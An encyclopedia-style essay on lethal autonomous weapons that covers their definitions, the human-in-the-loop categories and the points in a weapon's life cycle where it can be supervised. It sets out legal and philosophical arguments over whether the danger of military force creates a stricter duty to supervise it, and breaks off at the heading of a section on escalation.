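# Military responsibility for autonomous weapons and the supervision of lethal force

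## Autonomous weapons, supervision and the kinds of responsibility

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those tasks. United Nations documents call these lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Navies have had autonomous guns for use against incoming missiles since the 1970s. Small drones that find their own targets on the ground have now appeared in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty.

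Armed forces supervise all their means of killing because any of them can go wrong on a large scale and can widen a conflict. Supervision covers everything a military does to keep force within authorised and lawful bounds, from approving a weapon to investigating a strike. Autonomous weapons make supervision harder because no person performs the last steps of the attack. They raise the moral question of whether the danger of such force creates a duty of supervision stricter than ordinary care, and the legal question of what existing rules oblige states and commanders to do. The two questions need separate answers because a strike can be lawful and still morally wrong.

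### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition rests on three functions. Identifying means recognising an object as a possible target, selecting means choosing one object to attack, and engaging means applying force to it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that sensors typically detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a stored target profile. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

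Before an autonomous weapon is used, humans build it, choose the area and usually describe the kind of target. None of this makes the weapon less autonomous under the UN expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which says that a system remains within the characterisation of autonomous weapons when an operator sets the parameters of the target. States continued to argue over the wording until September 2026. That month, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair distinguished between attackers who pick out a particular enemy formation themselves and those who name only a category of object and leave the system to find members of it. A weapon that works from a category stays within the characterisation.

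This broad definition includes some old and simple devices. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the usual wording covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, none of which needs artificial intelligence. Narrower definitions also have problems. The British defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it possessed no autonomous weapons. Some scholars require that a weapon be able to change its internal states or rules during use. Lundgren and Wood object that no military could properly test a weapon that rewrote its own rules, so this definition would settle the legal debate in advance. They start with the broad definition and add whatever a given discussion needs, such as whether the weapon targets people or objects. That distinction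 matters in practice because an interceptor aimed at rockets raises fewer worries than a drone searching for people.

A remotely piloted drone also flies without a crew, but a person chooses what it hits. Russia, for example, fields attack drones in Ukraine that pilots steer through a trailing fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot break the connection.

Software that recommends targets does not itself apply force. Press reports describe Lavender, an Israeli system, as generating and ranking targets for a human to approve. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the Israeli military rejects that account and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. By contrast, the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, is an autonomous weapon because it can detect targets, select them and fire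 by itself once the crew has switched it on.

Many drones in Ukraine fall between these examples. An operator finds and designates a target, and software then steers the drone into it during the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Because a person selected the target, the drone falls outside the definition. For this reason, Lundgren and Wood prefer to speak of autonomous functions rather than autonomous vehicles. They argue that a machine that tracks a target a soldier has already identified is less troubling than one that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a soldier.

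### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, acts without a person supervising each engagement.

Whether a human is on or out of the loop is a matter of degree. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of an automatic sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, fires at anything that moves within a set area. Although the commander's ability to switch it off might seem to put a human on the loop, the gun selects and engages targets itself, and may do both faster than anyone could react. For this reason, the entry classes the sentry gun, Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile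 defence as out-of-the-loop systems, although each may allow some human control. A commander's ability to intervene effectively depends on how much time and information they have.

The loop terms are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India notes, and the degree of human control depends on how a force deploys the weapon as well as on its design. A weapon with a human on the loop still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because that person does not identify, select or engage targets. The US military's definition explicitly includes such weapons. A weapon can also change category in flight. If an operator is watching a munition, ready to abort, and the signal drops, the munition goes from having a human on the loop to having a human out of the loop.

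### Where supervision can happen

A soldier at a screen carries out only a small part of supervision. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group concluded in its 2023 report that states must comply with the law of armed conflict throughout a weapon's life cycle. A military can intervene at seven points in that cycle.

- In design, engineers and procurement officials settle what the sensors can tell apart, what the operator sees, and what the weapon does if it loses contact.
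- In testing, the force finds out how often the system mistakes one object for another, and under what conditions.
- Authorisation happens twice. A state approves the weapon for service, after a legal examination known as a weapons review, and a commander later approves its use in a particular operation.
- In setting limits, planners restrict the types of target, the area and the length of the mission.
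- Monitoring means following the weapon and its surroundings while it operates.
- To abort is to call off an attack or disable the weapon before it strikes.
- In an investigation, the force establishes what happened, deals with any wrongdoing and corrects the fault.

Much of the supervision of autonomous weapons takes place far from a battlefield. A briefing note from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the UN disarmament office UNODA published with the group's 2026 papers, identifies procurement as the phase when officials specify how humans and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check reliability. If a purchasing official accepts a weapon without an abort function, everyone who later operates it will lack that option.

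States differ on how far early supervision can replace late supervision. Türkiye told the expert group in September 2026 that human control need not mean constant direct control in every phase, and that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has already authorised. This argument is reasonable where the surroundings are predictable, as they often are for a ship defending itself in open water. It weakens as the surroundings become more varied, because limits set before launch protect only against what the planners foresaw. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works in most armed conflicts, raises this objection when it says that users have difficulty predicting and limiting the effects of these weapons.

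### One strike, five kinds of responsibility

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives into the target. Suppose a commander approves one for use against armoured vehicles on a stretch of road. The operator launches it, watches its video and can call it off. After twenty minutes, enemy jamming cuts the link. The munition keeps searching, as its designers built it to do. Its software matches a civilian bus to the profile of an armoured vehicle, and the munition strikes the bus and kills eleven passengers.

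Who is responsible? The word has at least five senses, and the bus yields a different answer for each.

Anyone or anything that helped to bring about the deaths is causally responsible for them, including the designers, the testers, the commander, the operator, the enemy's jammer and the munition itself. Causal responsibility does not imply fault. A machine can be causally responsible even if, as Lundgren and Wood hold, machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a morally relevant way.

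To be blameworthy, a person must also have done wrong without an adequate excuse, and ignorance or lack of control can be an excuse. The operator, who could do nothing once the link had gone, probably has one. If the commander knew that buses used the road at that hour and that jamming was common there, she took an avoidable risk with other people's lives. An official who had hidden test results showing that the software confused buses with armoured vehicles would be more plainly to blame than either.

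Answerability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those entitled to ask. The commander must explain why she chose the weapon, the road and the time, even if her explanation clears her of blame. Inquirers can rarely assign blame fairly until they have heard that explanation.

The passengers' families have suffered a loss whatever the inquiry finds. Liability to compensate determines who must pay for that loss, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Lawyers call it strict liability when it does not depend on fault. Under such a rule, the state might have to pay the families even if no individual deserved blame. If a commander had been reckless, the state's payment would not excuse him or her.

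All four of these senses concern a strike that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well, and it exists before any harm occurs and even if none ever does. The commander had such a duty towards everyone on the road from the moment she considered the attack. After the strike, her superiors also have a forward-looking duty to withdraw the munition until they know why it identified a bus as an armoured vehicle, and to reconsider a design that lets it keep searching after contact fails. A duty to supervise is forward-looking, and the claim that dangerous force makes this duty stricter is also about forward-looking responsibility.

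The commander can be responsible for what happened to the bus in one sense but not in another. Suppose instead that the munition had a well-designed device for ending the mission when the link failed, but a manufacturing defect that no reasonable test would have revealed disabled it. Nobody may then be to blame, but the commander must still explain herself, the families still have a claim to be considered, and the armed force must still find the defect in its remaining stock.

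### Four bodies of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. It requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. IHL already applies to autonomous weapons, as the Turkish outlet A News notes in its account of the Geneva talks. In the bus case, it governs which weapon is chosen and how the attack is planned and carried out.

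The rules of state responsibility determine when conduct counts as a state's own breach of international law and what the state then owes. A soldier on duty acts for the state, so if the attack on the bus broke IHL, the state may owe reparation even when no court has convicted anyone.

Criminal law punishes individuals and normally requires a guilty state of mind. A munition has none, so some critics fear that nobody will be punishable. *Warfare* responds that a human decided to use the weapon, but concedes that it may seem unfair to hold that person responsible for an unpredictable act. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

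Arms control works in advance, through agreements that prohibit or restrict a weapon. The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. It has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, its review conference gave its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two more years to develop an instrument, whose legal form has not been decided.

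### Use in late 2026 and the limits of the evidence

Defensive systems such as Phalanx have been in service for decades, and nobody seriously disputes that they are functionally autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine now routinely use last-mile autonomy. The Ukrainian defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, but it also said that a human makes the decision to use the technology, so the figure does not measure how many drones choose their own targets.

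The best-documented recent case of a drone choosing its own target is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and killed three people. Investigators found no antenna for reaching an operator. They found a commercial Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage of such drones, and its unencrypted code showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

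The account comes largely from Ukrainian officers and forensic staff, who belong to one side of the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, but this does not show what the software did in the final seconds. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, regards the strike as a less complete form of autonomy because humans chose the target area. If the reports are right, the strike still counts as autonomous under the functional definition, because no human selected the object.

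Evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is thinner. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist about a test two years earlier, in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed.

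Both armies have a strong reason to go further. A drone without a control link has no control signal that the enemy can jam or use to locate its pilot. The ICRC directly observes a growing use of autonomous weapons in combat, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International describes growing reports of testing and deployment. Both organisations want binding rules, and neither statement includes a count. McAuliffe also finds no reliable numbers, and judges that fully autonomous drones are a small share of those in use.

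Better reporting would only partly fill the gap. A drone with last-mile autonomy and one that selects its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer, so video of an attack will seldom show whether a person designated the target. Hindustan Times points out that the proof at Zaporizhzhia came from a computer that happened to be unencrypted. If the Russians had encrypted it, or the explosions had destroyed its data, the strike might have been recorded as an ordinary drone attack. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often armed forces use weapons that select their own targets, and an even poorer guide to how often those weapons hit the wrong thing.

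## Whether the danger of force makes the duty to supervise stricter

An armed force that does not know how often its weapons hit the wrong thing still has a duty to the people near the target. According to one argument, it owes them more than ordinary care because its weapons can do so much harm. The argument has three premises.

1. Whoever controls a source of grave danger to others owes them care that rises with the danger.
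2. Military force is such a source of danger.
3. Handing the task to a subordinate, a contractor or a machine does not discharge the duty.

If the premises are true, armed forces have a demanding duty to supervise force, and they still have this duty when a weapon selects and engages targets by itself. The conclusion leaves open what "stricter" means. A stricter duty may be ordinary care applied to a greater danger, as when a driver slows down near a school, or it may be a different kind of duty, under which even careful people must answer for the harm.

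### Testing the premises

Few people would deny that care should rise with danger, but it is harder to say why anyone may endanger others at all. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) points out that ordinary life would stop if nobody could impose any risk on anyone else. People may therefore drive if they hold a licence, are fit to drive and maintain their cars. But Lazar confines this permission to small risks that people impose on one another more or less equally. A family living below a loitering munition imposes no such risk on the force that launched it. The force therefore needs a better justification than a driver does, and that justification must include taking care.

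The care someone owes depends on their purpose as well as the danger. An ambulance driver may run a red light that a commuter may not, because a patient could die if the ambulance is late. Armed forces make a similar claim about defence. Danger therefore raises the care they owe only when other things are equal, and an urgent purpose can excuse taking less care.

The danger military force poses to others depends on the weapon, the place and the target. A naval gun such as Phalanx threatens few bystanders over open ocean but many in a busy harbour. The duty to supervise should be stricter where the danger is greater. Counting only the likely deaths per strike will understate that danger, because one mistaken strike can provoke retaliation and widen a conflict.

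The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons are an especially dangerous kind of force. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he rejects the best-known claims that they are inherently repugnant and argues that deploying them is usually reckless. He means out-of-the-loop weapons, which are hard to predict because they respond flexibly to their surroundings. An autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for a warship, or an autonomous tank might run over a civilian on its way to a legitimate target. He makes an exception for very remote places. He also raises the possibility that armed forces trust precise weapons enough to use them in places where accidents are bound to happen. If so, greater accuracy reduces the danger by less than test results suggest.

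The premise about delegation is false as a general rule. A householder who hires a qualified electrician has usually done all that ordinary care requires, and if the electrician starts a fire, the electrician is responsible. This is because a competent person has taken on the duty. A commander who gives a task to a captain also creates a second responsible person, although she must still oversee the captain. A munition cannot take on a duty, so when a commander gives it the task, all the care required must come from her and from the people who built, tested and approved the weapon. The premise is therefore stronger for machines than for people. For human contractors, it also depends on the work being dangerous, which courts have long treated as a special case.

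### Care in proportion to risk

Three rules from ordinary law can serve as models for a moral duty, whether or not any court would apply them to a battle. The simplest comes from an accident in New York harbour in January 1944, when a barge with nobody aboard broke loose and sank with its cargo. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant on the barge. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A person who omits a precaution is negligent when

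B < P × L

Few precautions remove a whole risk, so strictly one should compare B with the part of P × L that the precaution would remove.

In this invented example, an armed force expects to carry out 1,000 engagements with a weapon that misidentifies its target 0.5% of the time, and each mistake kills 3 civilians. It should expect 5 mistakes and 15 deaths. A human review before each attack would catch 60% of the mistakes and so prevent 9 deaths, or about one for every 111 reviews. Under Hand's rule, the force must carry out the reviews if their total burden is less than the loss of those 9 lives.

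| Invented figures for 1,000 engagements | Original weapon | Deadlier mistakes | More accurate weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of targets misidentified | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Deaths per mistake | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Expected deaths without review | 15 | 30 | 3 |
| Deaths that review prevents | 9 | 18 | 1.8 |

The required care rises with the danger. If each mistake killed six people, the force would have to accept twice the burden. But the rule stays the same, and a railway or a hospital could use it too. This model therefore justifies a great deal of military supervision without a special military standard.

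Supervision can also mean limiting in advance where a weapon may attack, rather than checking each attack. Suppose that four of the five expected mistakes would occur around one market. Putting the market off limits would prevent 12 deaths, three more than the reviews would, and cause no delay at the moment of attack. With that limit in place, the reviews would prevent only 1.8 more deaths. An armed force that reviewed every strike but left the market open to attack would fail Hand's test.

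The calculation also has weaknesses. It requires error rates, which armed forces seldom publish and may not know. It puts civilian lives on the same scale as money and time. It also uses averages, so it gives the same result whether 15 deaths occur over a year or in one afternoon. This matters for autonomous weapons because every copy of a program can make the same mistake on the same day, while soldiers mostly make their mistakes separately.

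### Liability without fault and duties that stay with their holder

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped. American courts developed a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities. The legal site Rethinking SLIC sets out the test, citing the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The activity, typically something like using explosives, must carry a significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is reasonably careful, and it must not be in common usage.

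Under strict liability of this kind, a military would compensate the victims of every mistaken strike. In the invented example, a force that carried out the reviews would still have to pay for the six remaining deaths, while under Hand's rule it would owe nothing for them. Strict liability would therefore give it a reason to launch fewer attacks as well as to review them.

But the rule does not oblige anyone to supervise. If a rich state skipped the reviews, killed all fifteen people and paid their families, few would accept that it had done its duty to the nine it could have saved. Strict liability is better suited to deciding who should bear the losses that care cannot prevent. Proposals for "war torts" would make that idea law between states.

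Rethinking SLIC also reports the objection that autonomous weapons might be safer than traditional ones, and would then have little in common with the activities that attract strict liability. But the test for strict liability concerns the danger that remains after everyone has taken care, so a weapon could meet it even if older weapons were more dangerous. The objection works better against a rule that covers only autonomous weapons, because a force could avoid strict liability under that rule by using less accurate artillery. If danger justifies strict liability for military force, it also justifies it for artillery.

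The third model comes from the law on hiring others to do dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to the curtains. A company is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence. The English Court of Appeal made an exception because the work was inherently dangerous, so the company had its own duty to see that somebody took precautions. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty.

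A defence ministry with such a duty could not answer a bereaved family by pointing to its contract with a software firm. It would need enough expertise, and enough access to the software, to check the firm's work. This makes the non-delegable duty the closest of the legal models to a duty of supervision. But the company in the cinema case was liable for other people's carelessness, and software cannot be careless. Rethinking SLIC explains that if a weapon goes on learning after delivery, its makers may have been unable to foresee what it would do. The test could instead be what a careful soldier would have done with the same information. If that soldier would have held fire, the armed force would have failed in its duty, even though no person made the mistake.

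After the strike on the bus, inquirers applying Hand's rule would look for a precaution that the force could reasonably have taken. Under strict liability they would not need to find one, and under a non-delegable duty the force could not excuse itself by blaming the manufacturer.

### How much risk soldiers should accept

The burden of supervision (B) usually includes more than money. It can include soldiers' lives, since a patrol may come under fire while it waits for a second look at a target. Michael Walzer took up this trade-off in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which shaped most later work on the ethics of war. Luban explains and defends a version of his answer in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011).

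Walzer started from the doctrine of double effect. It allows soldiers to attack a military target even if they foresee civilian deaths, as long as they do not intend those deaths and the deaths are not disproportionate to the military gain. He thought this let soldiers off too lightly, because they could escape blame just by narrowing their intentions. He argued that they must also intend *not* to harm civilians, and must show that intention through what he called due care, which means taking precautions even at some risk to themselves.

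Walzer's example was Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so any civilians could come out, although Germans could have come out shooting. Walzer thought people should expect this of a soldier rather than regard it as heroism. Waiting for someone to check a target is a similar precaution, since it gives civilians a better chance while putting the attackers at somewhat greater risk.

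In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that soldiers should take risks for civilians of their own state or under its effective control. They described a soldier as a citizen in uniform, and said that a state should put its soldiers' lives before those of other civilians.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied with imagined cases in which Hezbollah captures a kibbutz, an Israeli communal village. The civilians inside are first Israelis, then American supporters of Israel, then American protesters against its policies, and finally Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Only the civilians' nationality or opinions change between cases. Margalit and Walzer concluded that the soldiers must take the same risks in every case.

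The dispute changes the result of the Hand calculation. Suppose that delays from the 1,000 reviews would lead to two soldiers' deaths. If all lives count equally, the force must still carry out the reviews, because they save nine civilians. It could refuse only if it valued each soldier's life at more than 4.5 civilian lives. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, strictly applied, would allow it to refuse whenever the civilians belonged to the other side.

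Luban argues against giving soldiers' safety absolute weight, since a rule of proportionality would then have no point. He notes that the laws of war do not specify how much risk soldiers must accept, but also that they do not distinguish between one side's civilians and the other's. He would rather leave the decision about risk to the officers who write the rules of engagement than to soldiers under fire, because those officers have time to think and are not weighing their own lives. The same reasoning supports deciding before a battle how closely people will supervise a weapon.

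Luban had in mind wars like Kosovo in 1999, where NATO pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which reportedly made their strikes less precise. NATO suffered no combat deaths, while its strikes killed more than a thousand civilians. In his main example, Luban also assumes that attacks from a distance are less discriminating than fighting at close quarters. He concedes in a footnote that drones with "science-fiction capabilities" could reverse this. An autonomous weapon that identified targets better than a frightened patrol would protect both soldiers and civilians, making Walzer's demand much easier to meet.

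### Killing on a probability

People who approve attacks rarely know for certain whom they will kill. Lazar's *Risky Killing* concerns how that uncertainty affects how wrong the killing is. In its example, Allie, a demolition worker, is about to blow up a building for commercial reasons. In one version, nobody has heard a sound from inside, and the chance that someone is there is 1%. In another, she hears a voice that could be a television, and the chance is 80%. She goes ahead in both versions and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside.

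Lazar argues that the killing in the second version is objectively worse because it was riskier. Many philosophers would say instead that the killings are equally bad, but that in the second version Allie is more blameworthy or her decision was wrong given what she knew. Lazar's reasoning resembles Hand's. Let B now stand for the benefit of the demolition and V for the value of not killing an innocent person. By going ahead at an 80% risk, Allie treats B as worth at least 0.8V, so she values Bruce's life at no more than 1.25 times the profit. At 1%, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. The riskier act therefore shows greater disrespect for Bruce. It also makes his survival depend more on luck, and Lazar thinks people have an interest in being secure against such luck.

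An obvious objection is that this shows only how bad Allie is and nothing about her act. Lazar answers with a variation in which someone has secretly drugged her, making her reckless. She is probably blameless in this case, but he thinks her act shows Bruce just as much disrespect.

If Lazar is right, a review before an attack both saves lives and makes the remaining mistakes less grave wrongs, because it lowers the chance of a mistaken strike (from 0.5% to about 0.2% in the invented example). But Lazar judges gravity by the probability that the agent sincerely and sanely believes. A munition has no beliefs, so the probability must come from the person who launched it, and a commander who has never seen the test results may sincerely believe that the risk is tiny. Lazar's principle does not by itself oblige her to find out, but the danger argument does, because nobody can match care to a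 danger without trying to measure it.

Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* endorses using decision theory, which means weighing possible outcomes by their probabilities, to determine how sure an attacker must be. It rejects a fixed threshold like the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt. Engineers could easily program such a threshold, for instance by making a weapon hold fire whenever its confidence fell below 95%. But unless somebody adjusted the figure, the weapon would apply the same threshold to a lorry on an empty road and a lorry outside a school.

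Lazar (2015) also uses the principle to defend the common belief that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, since a civilian is almost always more likely to be innocent. Tadros, in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, doubts that the principle holds in general and suggests a narrower one, limited to intentional killing by people with just aims. A duty to check targets requires only that civilians have a right not to be killed by mistake when a reasonable check would have saved them, whether or not killing them is worse than killing soldiers.

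### What war permits and what defence requires

Rules for barges and cinemas may seem not to apply to war, because civil law treats death as an accident to avoid, whereas armies intend to kill, and soldiers are allowed to kill enemy soldiers without owing anyone compensation.

That permission has conditions, however. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, explain it as a set of rights that people give up. Soldiers give up their claim against attack by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. Civilians give up less. They have reason to accept that a necessary attack may kill some of them unintentionally, but only if the attackers scrupulously keep the harm in proportion. The bus passengers gave up nothing to a force that could, with little effort, have checked what it was attacking. So the permission to kill removes the lawful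 deaths of enemy soldiers from the L in Hand's formula, but civilian deaths still count.

The objection is stronger against strict liability. A state under invasion did not choose the dangerous activity in the way a mill owner chooses to build a reservoir. It seems harsh to make that state pay for every accident in a defence it conducted carefully.

A second objection is that defenders may not have time for supervision. The crew of a warship may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and having a human check each shot could get them killed. But under Hand's rule the crew would have no duty to check, because the burden of checking would exceed any harm it prevented. They would have to take care earlier, by testing the gun, keeping friendly aircraft clear and switching the gun on only under threat. The danger argument therefore does not support requiring a human in the loop in every case.

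Urgency does not always excuse weak supervision. A munition that circles a road for twenty minutes leaves time for someone to look at the target. An armed force can also create its own time pressure by buying weapons that act faster than its staff can follow. In that case, the burden of slowing them down should not count fully as a reason to supervise them less.

### If machines make fewer mistakes

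If autonomous weapons hit the wrong target less often than soldiers do, the danger of force would be a reason to use them. Skerker and colleagues, who themselves object to these weapons, accept that they could make fewer such errors. Soldiers make mistakes of fact, such as taking a camera for a gun, and mistakes of execution, such as reacting a moment too late. A machine that processed more data and never grew tired could avoid many mistakes of both kinds, even if it had no moral judgement.

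The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. He concluded that in a just war, a state must use remotely piloted drones instead of crewed aircraft if it can do so without losing significant capability. Strawser did not extend this duty to autonomous weapons, because he thought the principled objections to them were strong enough to override it.

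In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary of his position on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Erich Riesen argues that a state should also spare its soldiers the risk of psychological harm and of guilt for wrongful killing, both of which a drone pilot in Nevada can suffer. On this argument, an autonomous weapon need only follow the laws of war as well as the average weapon with a human in the loop.

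Riesen adds that machines can be more cautious than soldiers. A soldier who sees an armed man may shoot out of fear, but a robot can wait. Because its destruction is not directly a moral loss, commanders could require more certainty before it fired and could use nonlethal force more often. Riesen cites John Canning's hope for a machine that would target weapons instead of the people carrying them. He acknowledges that remotely operated machines share this advantage. The advantage also creates a difficulty for lethal machines, because killing is harder to excuse when the robot has no life to defend.

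This is a strong case, but it depends on supervision. For Riesen, the obligation to use autonomous weapons begins only when they reliably follow the laws of war, and he expects operators to deploy them in the conditions they were built for. A state that adopted the weapons on these grounds would therefore take on a heavy duty to test their reliability and restrict their use to those conditions.

His argument about blame is less convincing. He thinks it is better to spread culpability over many people than to place it all on one, just as it is better for a hundred people to be in slight pain than for one to be in agony. He allows that spreading responsibility might make drone pilots less careful, but replies that it cannot change how a machine behaves. But it could change how carefully designers, testers and commanders work, and the machine's behaviour depends on them.

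Leveringhaus gives three answers to the claim that humans err too. He argues that autonomous weapons would not replace soldiers in most operations against people, so the soldiers' errors would continue. He also thought machines were unlikely to do better than humans, although he was writing about the technology of 2022. His most durable answer is that a fully armed system can do far more damage than any single soldier.

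Total harm can also rise even as each attack becomes more accurate. Suppose the error rate fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, but cheaper weapons led the force to carry out 10,000 engagements instead of 1,000. At an average of three deaths per error, expected deaths would rise from 15 to 30. Who would bear the extra risk also matters, and Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, regard the fair redistribution of risk as the crucial moral question.

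### Objections that do not depend on error rates

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the weapons never hit a civilian. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a machine ought not to make life-and-death decisions, whether or not it could make them acceptably well. In an army, authority passes from one responsible person to another, and whoever delegates it must oversee the recipient. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. Asaro also thinks that the laws of war require human interpretation. To judge proportionality, for example, someone must weigh lives against a military aim when neither has a fixed value. He would also object if a person approved a list of targets without enough time or information.

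Asaro's claim resembles the premise about delegation but goes further. Under the danger argument, a commander may give a task to a machine but remains answerable for the result. Asaro argues that she may never give a machine the decision to kill.

Leveringhaus doubts that the machine's part in the decision makes so much difference. Someone who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers has already decided to kill, and the weapon determines only which of them will die. A mortar crew also leaves that to chance. He does not believe that NATO's bomber pilots, at 15,000 feet over Kosovo, were thinking mainly about the value of human life either. If the indignity lies in dying without anyone's individual attention, it is common in modern war. He does think something is lost, because a soldier can show mercy or refuse an order, whereas the machine will carry out its program. But he thinks large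 humanitarian gains could outweigh this loss.

Skerker and colleagues base their objection to autonomous weapons on what they call the martial contract. People who volunteer for military service give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers and gain permission to attack them in return. They can grant this permission only to someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding what another person's life means to that person. That understanding comes from having a life of one's own to value and lose. A machine has no such life, so no soldier can have granted it permission to kill.

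An officer who may kill enemy soldiers cannot pass that permission on to an autonomous weapon, just as a tax accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. An officer who deploys such a weapon therefore wrongs even the enemy soldiers he could rightly have shot himself. A missile officer on a submarine does not commit this wrong, however distant the target, because he makes the targeting decision.

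The authors mainly want to explain why many people find killing by machine repellent, and they take no position on whether the objection outweighs better results. They assume that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal rights to fight, which many philosophers deny. They also set aside the harder case of conscripts.

Skerker and colleagues make their most important concession about simple weapons. They agree with critics that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is only a tool, so the person who uses it does the killing. Their objection therefore applies to future machines that could follow the rules of war, and not to a drone that matches shapes to a stored profile. The danger argument is strongest against that kind of drone, which is more likely than the future machines to mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle.

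### When the machine is more accurate than the soldier

Protecting civilians and keeping the decision to kill in human hands usually require similar things. They come apart as machines improve.

| Case | Danger argument | Asaro's claim | Martial contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude drone hunting people in a town | Keep it out, or restrict it tightly | Forbidden | No separate objection |
| Very accurate machine attacking soldiers, costly review | May favour the machine, after thorough testing | Forbidden without a human decision | Wrongs the soldiers |
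| Automatic gun firing at missiles near an air route | Requires care for passing aircraft | No objection unless it may take lives | No objection |

Accuracy alone is a poor reason to remove a human reviewer, because a reviewer who can only cancel attacks cannot add a wrongful one. Asaro makes the related point that if a machine could tell civilians from soldiers better than people can, an army could use it to advise its own soldiers. The case for removing the reviewer has to rest on the delays, missed targets or soldiers' deaths that review causes.

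Suppose, with invented figures again, that soldiers acting alone misidentify 0.5% of their targets and a machine misidentifies 0.1%, and that each mistake kills three civilians. Over 1,000 engagements, the soldiers would kill 15 civilians and the machine 3. A reviewer who caught 60% of the machine's mistakes would save 1.8 lives. If the delays from review led to two soldiers' deaths, Hand's rule would no longer require review, because two deaths outweigh the 1.8 lives saved. Asaro would still require it, even though it would raise total deaths slightly, from 3 to 3.2.

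Requiring a person to decide has much worse consequences if jamming makes review impossible. The force must then call off the attacks, use the machine alone, with three expected civilian deaths, or use soldiers alone, with fifteen. The danger argument supports using the machine. Anyone who holds that only a person may decide to kill must either give up the attacks or accept twelve more expected civilian deaths, in addition to any losses among the soldiers sent in the machine's place.

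## Escalation and the duty to prevent accidental war

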